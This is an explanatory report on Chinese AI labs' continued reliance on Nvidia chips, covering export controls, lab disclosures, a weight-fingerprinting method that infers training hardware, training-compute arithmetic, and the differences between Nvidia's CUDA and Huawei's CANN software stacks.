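# Why Chinese AI labs still train their leading models on Nvidia chips

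## What the August 2026 report said, and the background to it

On 10 August 2026, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Chinese laboratories still train the country's most advanced AI models on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and that the cost of moving to Chinese chips is slowing Beijing's push for technological self-sufficiency. The article, *China's top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips*, was based on interviews with a named researcher at a Shanghai-affiliated institute and unnamed people from the industry.

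According to a Mexican university's digest of the article, Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Nvidia chips*, the newspaper argued that AI developers everywhere write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A lab that wants to use Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, would therefore have to rewrite and re-optimise a large amount of complex code, which could add half or more to the time and cost of a project. The newspaper acknowledged that finished models already run on Chinese chips without much trouble, and that Meituan had trained a very large model, LongCat-2.0, entirely on a Chinese cluster.

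The article did not establish which labs train which models on which chips. It gave DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of China's best-known AI start-ups, as examples of an easier and a harder migration, but it only estimated what such a move might take and did not show that either company had made one.

### Three claims in one

The article makes three independent claims: labs train the leading Chinese models on Nvidia chips, the cost of switching is what delays a change, and most of that cost comes from software.

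Other observers agree about which chips the training runs on. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), published in the same newspaper in June, said that no top Chinese model was known to have had its pre-training, the largest stage of training, on domestic chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis by Blablová and Rahman for the research group Epoch AI, found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek rely primarily on Nvidia. In November Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the news agency AFP that Chinese companies were still training on cutting-edge Nvidia chips (*China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, China Money Network, 2026). These are the judgements of outsiders, and labs have reasons to keep quiet about their hardware. The claim also depends on which models count as "leading". Shen's statement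 opened an article about five models that developers had trained on local chips, so it can only be right if none of the five is a top model or if the local chips did some lesser part of the training.

The claim about delay is harder to check because it is about causes. Even if moving to Ascend took no extra work, a lab might stay with Nvidia because Huawei could not deliver enough chips, because Huawei's chips were slower, or because the lab could still get Nvidia computing power some other way. There is little doubt that the move does take work. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the Asia Society's account of China's main AI conference, describes labs that cope with scarce computing power partly by having engineers spend time adapting models to domestic chips. That does not establish whether these labs would switch if the work were no longer needed.

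The claim about software has the least evidence behind it. Observatorio Global UDLAP lists software as one major hurdle. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready*, went further in its summary of the article and suggested that the chips may no longer be the biggest obstacle. Yet the best-known attempt to switch points at least partly to hardware. When DeepSeek tried to use Ascend chips for a model it planned to call R2, reportedly under pressure from the authorities, it ran into unstable performance and slower links between chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. The slow links are mostly a hardware problem, though the unstable performance could have come from either software or hardware.

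### Why a switch is on the agenda

The US and Chinese governments are both pushing Chinese labs away from Nvidia. The United States bars exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China because advanced AI can have military uses. In 2026 it loosened the rules for an older chip, the H200, in return for a 25% share of the sales. But the US conditions have complicated shipments, and the Chinese government is reportedly reluctant to let companies buy the chip.

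That reluctance is policy. On 29 April 2026 Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, told a summit in Fuzhou that Chinese AI had to take "the path of independent innovation" to withstand containment. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) links the speech to the lack of H200 imports that spring. The government also requires publicly funded AI data centres to use at least 50% domestic chips. Zafar's *NVIDIA’s GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip*, citing an earlier South China Morning Post story, reports that this rule began as a guideline in Shanghai. Operators of those centres had already complained about software when they tried to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. The quota covers publicly funded centres, so it does not by itself apply to a cluster that a private lab owns or rents.

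Chinese chips have taken over much of the home market. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) names Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head as the companies that have gained most. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, puts shipments of AI chips to Chinese data centres at about two million in the first half of 2026. Chinese buyers use Chinese chips in great numbers, but the labs with the best models mostly do not use them to train those models.

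### What the chips do, and why training takes thousands of them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To process text, a computer converts it into numbers and multiplies them by the parameters, layer by layer, in the form of large matrices. An ordinary processor handles a few streams of instructions quickly, while an AI accelerator, or AI chip, carries out thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the company first designed to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games but which also suit this arithmetic. Other companies design chips for AI from the start. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip industry* (Cao, 2026) describes Chinese technology groups choosing such custom chips, known as ASICs, over general-purpose GPUs.

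No single chip can train a leading model, partly because none has enough memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at two bytes each, they fill about 5.6 terabytes, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take seventy of them just to hold the model. Training needs several times as much again, because the system also keeps a running record of how to adjust each parameter.

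Time is the other reason. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only part of itself, about 104 billion parameters, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out the corrections. With ten trillion tokens of text, a round number for the sake of the example, the sum is

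6 × 104 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed (its utilisation), one chip would need roughly 500 years to finish it. Ten thousand chips would need 18 days, provided they lost no speed by working together.

Chips lose some performance when they work together in a cluster, and how much depends on the links between them. Engineers usually split the model across a group of chips and then make many copies of the group. Each copy processes a different batch of text and calculates its own corrections to the model's parameters. The copies then exchange and average their corrections, and every copy updates its parameters. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times. At each step the whole cluster can go no faster than its slowest chip, and chips that are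 waiting for data do no useful work. A fault in one chip can stop all of them until engineers restart the run from the last saved copy. A chip that looks adequate on its own can therefore do badly in a cluster of ten thousand, which is why Blablová and Rahman compare Chinese and American hardware on data transfer as well as computing power.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A model is trained in three stages, and each puts a different load on the hardware. In pre-training, it learns from trillions of tokens of text, usually by predicting the next token. This is the most demanding stage, and the one in which thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet good at following instructions.

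Post-training turns the pre-trained model into a useful product. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data in this stage. Fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training system adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Post-training generally takes less computing power than pre-training, but it can still be a big undertaking. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from its predecessor, K3, rather than from scratch. It put K3 through large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas and replaced some of its internal layers with ones that need less computation.

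Inference means running the finished model to answer users. The parameters no longer change, so the chips have no corrections to exchange. One copy of a large model may still need dozens of chips, but each copy can work independently, so an operator can serve more users by adding copies.

When companies say they "trained" a model, they do not always specify whether they mean pre-training, post-training or both. Tech Buzz China complains that Huawei did not specify in one statement which stage had used Ascend chips.

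### Nvidia's chips and Huawei's

Nvidia releases its chips in generations. The Hopper generation, which dates from 2022, includes the H100 and the later H200, which has more memory. It also includes two models made for China to stay within successive American limits: the H800, which has slower links between chips, and the H20, which has much lower computing speed. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own CPU. The American ban applies to Blackwell and the newer Rubin generation.

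DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model it developed on Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. Tom's Hardware put the cluster behind R1 at 50,000 Hopper chips: 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. A lab also uses its chips for experiments and for serving customers, so this total is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. But it does explain why a company would come to build all its software around Nvidia.

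Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. The 910C is the established model and the 950 is newer. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported in September that Huawei had brought forward its schedule for the next generation by several quarters. Judgements made about Ascend in 2025 may therefore not hold for the chips a lab can order in 2027.

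CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, together with the libraries and tools that Nvidia and others have built on it since 2007. CANN is Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips. In the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek and Huawei published free tools that build on CANN (Uko, 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*).

### The labs

Seven companies come up repeatedly in the argument over chips, and they have released models in quick succession. 凤凰网's *中国AI闪电战* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Bloomberg story, counted five major Chinese releases in the eight weeks before 4 August 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3. DeepSeek followed in September with the 552-billion-parameter V4.1-Flash, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (2026).

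| Lab | What it is | Model family | A recent model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Start-up in Hangzhou | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | Peng |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up in Beijing | Kimi | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | 问舟 |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud group | Qwen | Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | 凤凰网 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | AI company in Beijing | GLM | GLM-5.3 (by November 2026) | 问舟 |
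| MiniMax | AI company in Shanghai | MiniMax M series | M4 (December 2026) | Chi and Xu |
| ByteDance | Owner of the video app Douyin | Seed | Seed-OSS series | Chi and Xu |
| Meituan | Food-delivery group | LongCat | LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | Chi and Xu |

Alibaba has a commercial reason to make domestic chips work, because it designs AI chips through T-Head and rents out computing power through its cloud business. DeepSeek has no chip business and has instead formed close ties with Huawei. According to Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Huawei supplies hardware that DeepSeek could not otherwise buy in sufficient quantity, and DeepSeek supplies the demanding models and the engineering that Huawei needs to show that its chips work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's platform by 2028, perhaps by 2027.

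The best of these models are close to the American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models with downloadable parameters take to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier, and on 3 December put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Anyone with enough storage can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but an open-weight model like this is only partly open, because its maker can publish the parameters and keep the training code private. That helps to explain why Observatorio Global UDLAP's digest gives Kimi K3 as an example of a closed-source model, although Shen, in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, had described it as open-weight a month before. An outside engineer can use the published parameters to run Kimi K3 on other chips, but would also need Moonshot's training code to repeat its training there.

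## What "trained on Nvidia chips" means, and what shows it

The statement that a lab "trained" a model on Nvidia chips can mean several things, because different steps may run on different hardware. One machine sets the starting values of the model's parameters, or weights. A cluster then does the pre-training, and another may do the post-training. The lab may later use different hardware to build a new version from the old one. A lab that is short of computing power has good reason to use whatever it can get at each step.

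The August claim is mainly about pre-training, so the most useful definition is that a lab trained a model on Nvidia chips if those chips did all or nearly all of the computation in pre-training. Creating the model's starting values takes a negligible amount of computation and does not count. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its December 2024 model, attributes about 5,000 of 2.79 million chip-hours to post-training, so it hardly matters which chips did that part of V3's training. The reinforcement learning behind a 2026 model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro probably takes much more computation. A lab that pre-trained such a model on Nvidia chips and post-trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips would have moved a significant part of its training to Huawei, even though the model would still count as trained on Nvidia chips.

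The definition doesn't depend on where the chips are or who owns them. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, gave the example in China Money Network of a customer in Shenzhen who logs in to use Nvidia GPUs in Johor, Malaysia. A Chinese lab that pre-trains a model this way has trained it on Nvidia chips, even though no chip has entered China. A lab may also have Nvidia chips in its own building and use them only to serve customers. Proof that a lab has access to certain chips therefore doesn't establish that it trained a particular model on them.

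### Which models count as leading

Newspapers and analysts use the word "leading" loosely. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the only Chinese model that fitted the strictest sense of the word in December 2026. It ranked first among open-source models on Agent Arena at its release, and Raschka's comparison put it about three months behind the closed American models. Both comparisons leave out models whose makers keep the parameters private. In a looser sense, the word covers the newest large model from every lab competing for the top places. China Money Network names Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek as start-ups whose recent models have put pressure on American rivals.

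Which models count as leading matters because Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on custom AI chips. Counting LongCat-2.0 as a leading model means giving up the claim that Chinese labs train all their leading models on Nvidia chips. The claim that they train most of them on Nvidia chips depends on the evidence about the other labs.

### What the labs disclose

The simplest evidence would be a lab's own statement of which chips it used, but many developers make none. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, looked for such statements among the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The team came from Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Their program searched each model's description page, code repository and any linked paper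 for words that point to a chip maker. It found signs of Nvidia for 1,581 of 3,876 models (41%) and no usable sign of any maker for more than 40%.

The program could assign a model to Nvidia on the word "cuda" alone, and it used a language model to decide where the signs were weaker. But description pages often include sample code for running the finished model, and code for an Nvidia GPU usually contains "cuda", whatever chips the developer trained on. Huawei's signs have the same problem, because a developer may mention "ascend" or "cann" only to explain how to run the model on Ascend chips. The audit therefore probably overstates how many models come with real information about their training. It also covers developers from every country and selects models by downloads, not ability, so the 41% figure does not describe leading Chinese models.

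In their audit, Ríos and colleagues could find Huawei's Ascend chips in the training documentation of only one notable lab, Zhipu. DeepSeek had not named Ascend in its model descriptions or technical reports, although press reports said it had trained V4, its April 2026 model, on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips. That could mean that both makes were used for pre-training, or that Huawei's chips were used only for some of the post-training. V4 would count as trained on Nvidia chips only in the second case. Ríos and colleagues add that some information about hardware exists only in Chinese-language announcements.

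Closed models are no better documented. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for 38% of the closed ones, and Ríos and colleagues point out that developers must have reported it directly for an even smaller share.

The record is clearer for earlier years. Blablová and Rahman counted 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in the same database and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Some of these models came out of joint projects with American, Australian or British institutions, where the developers could use chips abroad. Even without those projects, a clear majority of the models relied on Nvidia. This reliance explains why Chinese labs had so much Nvidia code and experience by 2025. But the count stops at 2024, so it can't show which chips the labs used in 2026, after further American restrictions and with newer Chinese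 chips on the market.

Job advertisements also give some evidence of the hardware companies use. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* draws on advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba, and concludes that Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia while they explore domestic alternatives. This kind of evidence is fairly reliable because a company has little reason to recruit people for skills it does not need. But an advertisement does not show which chips trained which model, and an engineer hired for knowing Nvidia's software may work only on inference.

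### The Moonshot documents and the American allegations

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on financing documents that name Moonshot as a customer for Nvidia's newest chips. The documents concern a loan to another company and do not appear to be a filing by Moonshot. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The rent was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States.

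The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin had borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank to buy them, pledging the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. It bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and it is unclear how that company got them.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Nvidia said the firms involved are not its customers and get no support from it. Super Micro, which makes the servers, said it does not do business with those firms.

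Even if the documents are accurate, they are weak evidence about training. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips each, so 32 of them would hold 256, too few to pre-train a model of Kimi K3's size in a reasonable time. Moonshot had already released K3 in July, a month before the deal. It could have used the servers for experiments, post-training or answering users.

American officials have made more direct allegations. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, wrote in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Earlier, before a DeepSeek release, a senior Trump administration official said that the company had trained the new model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical indicators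 that might reveal it, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The officials may well have had good intelligence, but they published no technical evidence, so nobody outside the government could check their claims.

### How a chip leaves a trace in a model

*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, released in November 2026 by the non-profit research group Unemployment Labs, sets out a way for outsiders to infer the hardware from the published weights alone. Its author, Will DePue, is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group.

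The method relies on how computers produce random numbers. Before training starts, engineers normally give each weight a small random starting value. An algorithm computes these seemingly random values from a number called the seed. The same seed and settings always produce the same values, which lets engineers repeat an experiment exactly. In PyTorch, the widely used software framework that DePue examined, this algorithm is called Philox. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains the chip's role.

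A GPU creates billions of starting values quickly by dividing the work among many threads, which are sequences of instructions that run in parallel. Each thread has its own list of random numbers, determined by the seed. Suppose there are T threads, numbered from 0. Thread 0 fills positions 0, T, 2T and so on in a matrix of weights, while thread 1 fills positions 1, T + 1, 2T + 1 and so on. Which number goes in which position therefore depends on T. T depends on the chip, because for a large matrix PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per processor core, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor.

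| Chips | Generation | Processor cores | Threads (cores × 2,048) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

A slightly simplified example is position 300,000 in a large matrix. An H800 has only 270,336 threads, so it reaches this position in the second round, and the position receives the second number on thread 29,664's list. A B200 has enough threads to reach it in the first round, so the position receives the first number on thread 300,000's list. The two values are unrelated, even though the seed is the same. In a matrix with fewer positions than threads, all these chips would produce identical values, so only large matrices can distinguish the chips.

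Training then changes almost all the weights, but traces of the starting values remain. Some weights hardly change, such as those for tokens that never occurred in the training text. The others keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

To find the chip, DePue's search generates the starting values that each candidate combination of seed and thread count would have produced, and measures how closely they resemble the published weights. It covers about six trillion combinations and keeps the one that fits best. A second test applies that combination, unchanged, to weights not used in the search. Unemployment Labs also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

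### Why the matches are not coincidences

A short calculation shows how such a faint resemblance can be decisive. Think of a trained weight as the sum of two parts: what is left of its starting value, and the change that it underwent in training. If the changes are typically 200 times as large as the remainders, the correlation between trained weights and starting values is about 1/200, or 0.005. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation at all.) Nobody could see a correlation of 0.005 in a graph. But between two unrelated lists of n numbers, the correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of only about 1/√n. A correlation of r over n weights therefore lies about

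r ÷ (1/√n) = r√n

standard deviations above what chance would give. With 100 million weights, √n is 10,000, and a correlation of 0.005 is 50 standard deviations, or 50 sigma, above chance.

A search through trillions of combinations will also find some matches by luck, and the result has to beat the best of these. The probability that one wrong combination reaches z sigma is roughly e^(−z²/2). Among N wrong combinations, the luckiest should come out near the value of z at which N × e^(−z²/2) equals 1. Solving for z gives

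z ≈ √(2 ln N) = √(2 ln(6 × 10¹²)) ≈ 7.7.

Unemployment Labs puts the figure at about 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six models that match Blackwell ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test reaches 20 sigma. The formula assumes that the weights are independent, but even if they are not fully so, the margin is too wide for luck to be a serious explanation.

A high sigma value does not prove that the device was an Nvidia chip, because another device might lay out the numbers in the same way. DePue found that the MI300X, an accelerator made by Nvidia's main American competitor, AMD, produces the same layouts as the two kinds of Blackwell chip when an operator configures it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. The two makers' chips differ slightly in how they carry out one of the calculations, so DePue compared the last digits. According to Owen, the two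 makes give different results for 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs still considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a lab would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way, and the United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

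A failed search proves much less than a successful one, because the lab may have used other chips, an unusual seed, or different software. PyTorch accepts about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ seeds, and six trillion combinations cover only a tiny fraction of them. The search can succeed only if the engineers chose a seed within the range it covers, such as a small, memorable number.

DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had stated what hardware they used, and its results matched in every case. For one of them, Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, the method indicated a chip with 152 cores, and the model's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. Matching all 24 is a good result, but the sample is small. A method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time.

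### What the weights show about each lab

The Chinese labs fall into three groups in DePue's readings: those whose newest models match Blackwell, those whose newest readable models match the older Hopper generation, and Meituan on its own.

| Lab | Latest model that matches Hopper | Models that match Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026): B200 or B300; V4-Pro (April 2026): GB200 or GB300 |
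| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and Kimi K3.1 Pro: GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026): B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group, owner of the payment app Alipay | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026): GB200 or GB300 |
| Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | The newest models that the method could read | None |
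| Meituan | None; no Nvidia trace found | None |

Most of the attention went to the Blackwell matches, because the United States requires a licence to export those chips to China and nobody has reported one. But the Hopper matches matter just as much to whether Chinese labs train on Nvidia chips at all. The newest readable models from nine of the ten labs in the table contain an Nvidia trace. These labs include Alibaba, despite its own chip business, and Zhipu, the lab whose training documentation mentions Ascend chips, according to the Hugging Face audit. Both findings about Zhipu can be true, because a company can train one model on Ascend chips and another on Nvidia's.

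A Hopper match cannot distinguish the export-compliant H800 from the H100 or H200, because all three have the same number of cores and leave the same trace. The more exact identifications come from the labs themselves. DeepSeek disclosed that it used H800s for V3, and Moonshot disclosed the same for Kimi K2 and K2.5. Unemployment Labs lists no such disclosure for V4 or K3. If the American official was referring to V4, DeepSeek did not remove every technical indicator after all.

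The biggest gap in the argument is that the trace directly identifies only the chip that generated a model's starting weights, not the chips that trained it. Generating those weights takes very little time, so a lab could in principle do it on one Nvidia server and then train on a cluster of another make. DePue acknowledges this, and describes the trace as support for the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training, not as proof. Normally, the training program generates the starting weights when it launches, on the same chips that then do the training. The 24 checks also support this assumption, because the chips DePue's method identified matched the ones the developers had disclosed using for training every time. The checks are weaker evidence about a lab that owns several makes of chip, because a lab with only one make can't start a model on another.

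This gap matters most for DeepSeek. A Blackwell trace in V4 is consistent with press reports that DeepSeek used Nvidia and Huawei chips together. The company could have done most of the pre-training on Blackwell chips and moved a later stage to Huawei's Ascend chips. It could also have used Ascend chips for part of the pre-training. We can't tell from the weights alone which it did.

A trace may reflect only part of a model's training, as two of Moonshot's models show. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, consists mostly of older weights that match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. The older weights indicate which chips did the pre-training, while the small part indicates that Moonshot had begun to use Blackwell chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3, as expected, because Moonshot built it from K3. Its Blackwell trace is therefore evidence about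 K3's pre-training, not about which chips did the additional reinforcement learning in the autumn. Because the two models share a pre-training run, the six Blackwell matches represent five separate runs.

The missing trace is consistent with Meituan's statement that it trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese hardware, but only weakly confirms it. The method also requires published weights, so it cannot be used on closed models.

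The weights also don't show where a chip was, who owned it or whether anyone broke American law. A lab that rents Blackwell chips in Malaysia and a lab that uses smuggled ones in China would leave the same trace. Some press coverage blurred these points. According to Owen, the technology site TechCrunch wrote that labs had trained the models on restricted chips, whereas DePue's conclusion covers only the creation of the weights. The Ukrainian version of that story, Сизов (2026), *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, opens the same way, but later cautions that the labs did not necessarily do all the training on Nvidia chips and that the chips may have been in data centres abroad.

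### What arithmetic can check

Arithmetic cannot identify the make of a chip, but it can test whether a cluster that a lab has disclosed was big enough for the job. DeepSeek-V3 is the best case to try it on, because DeepSeek published all the necessary numbers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the work comes to

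6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H800 has a theoretical speed of about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, the same as an H100. At 35% utilisation, it achieves about 346 trillion. Dividing the work by this speed gives 9.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 2.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million H800 hours for pre-training. The company used 2,048 of the chips, so the run would have taken about 54 days.

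The close agreement depends partly on the choice of 35% utilisation. The same calculation gives 3.1 million hours at 30% and 2.1 million at 45%. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, for which the chip's theoretical speed is twice as high, so 35% of the 16-bit speed is a convenient summary rather than a measurement of how well the chips worked. The calculation does show that DeepSeek's account is plausible. If the company had secretly used a cluster five times as large, it would have had to waste most of it or do a great deal of work that it did not mention.

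Unemployment Labs applied the same method to the models that match Blackwell. It assumed 35% utilisation and a training run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also had to assume that each lab trained the model on the kind of chip that created its weights.

| Model | Blackwell chips: low end | Most likely number | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
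| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

The ranges are wide because each input changes the estimate proportionally. Moonshot would have needed half as many chips if it trained K3 for twice as long as DePue supposed, and twice as many if it used twice as much text. For V3, the same procedure gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048, but none of the 2026 models can be checked as cleanly. Owen notes that DePue expresses little confidence in the estimates. They are still good enough to show that the 256 chips in the disputed Moonshot documents would be about a tenth of the cluster that trained K3.

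Unemployment Labs priced the chips at about $70,000 each, based on a Wall Street Journal report that some 36,000 Blackwell chips were going into a site in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the largest of the five clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million, and all five together more than half a billion dollars. Using the low and high ends of the ranges instead of the best estimates, the total could be from about $180 million to $1.9 billion. These sums cover only the hardware for the final training runs, not the experiments that precede them, and DePue thinks the labs' total spending on export-controlled chips is probably in the billions. A lab that rented its chips would have paid only for the months it used them. Even the cluster behind Kimi K3 would take up less than a tenth of ByteDance's Malaysian site, by DePue's best estimate.

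## How CUDA and CANN work, and why code for one does not run on the other

Most of an AI researcher's code is in Python and has few references to the chip. It sits on top of several layers of libraries and compilers. The lowest layer consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. A lab that leaves Nvidia can keep most of its Python code but has to replace its kernels, because they are written for a specific chip design.

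### The layers of the two stacks

CUDA and CANN have the same general structure, and most of Nvidia's components have a Huawei counterpart.

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets researchers describe and train a model in Python | PyTorch | PyTorch or MindSpore |
| Connection to the chip | Finds the right kernel for each operation | Built into PyTorch | torch_npu |
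| Maths libraries | Supply ready-made kernels for common operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator libraries |
| Communication library | Moves and combines data across chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Kernel language | Lets engineers write new kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Compiler | Translates kernels into the chip's instructions | NVCC | BiSheng |
| Runtime and driver | Allocate memory and start kernels | CUDA runtime and driver | CANN runtime and Ascend driver |

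Labs can program Ascend chips with either PyTorch or MindSpore, Huawei's own framework. Huawei's *Resource Download Center* offers an adapted PyTorch that relies on an extension called torch_npu. (NPU, for neural processing unit, is Huawei's name for its accelerators.) When a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices, the framework checks which device holds them and calls the kernel registered for that device. Nvidia's kernels come with PyTorch under the device name "cuda", and torch_npu adds Huawei's under "npu". In the simplest case, an engineer imports the extension, changes the device name and runs the same program.

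The communication libraries are also easy to exchange at this level. NCCL and HCCL can both average the corrections from all copies of a model during training, and a PyTorch program calls either one through the same function. The program then works on both platforms, though its speed depends on how well each library uses the links between the chips.

At lower levels of the software stack, the code is not interchangeable. Nvidia's compiler translates CUDA C++ into an intermediate instruction set called PTX, which the driver turns into instructions for a particular GPU. Huawei's compiler produces instructions for its Ascend chips. A compiled CUDA program cannot run on an Ascend chip because Nvidia and Ascend chips have different instruction sets. Recompiling the source code for Ascend would not work either, because CUDA code divides work among thousands of small threads, and Huawei designed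 its established chips without them.

### Many threads or a few large cores

Each streaming multiprocessor on an Nvidia GPU can keep up to 2,048 threads in progress. The threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and all threads in a warp carry out the same instruction on different data. Engineers call this design SIMT, for "single instruction, multiple threads". Its main advantage is that it hides delays, and the programmer only has to supply enough threads for this to work. Fetching a number from the chip's main memory takes hundreds of clock cycles, but while one warp waits, the multiprocessor works on another.

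Ascend chips have fewer, larger cores than Nvidia GPUs, with specialised units. Cube units multiply matrices, vector units apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once (a design called SIMD), and scalar units handle addresses and control. *Towards Efficient Multi-Scale Deformable Attention on NPU* (2025) notes that the Ascend 910B2C has no SIMT design, so it cannot hide memory delays by switching between many threads. Instead, the programmer has to arrange for the next piece of data to arrive while the core works on the current one.

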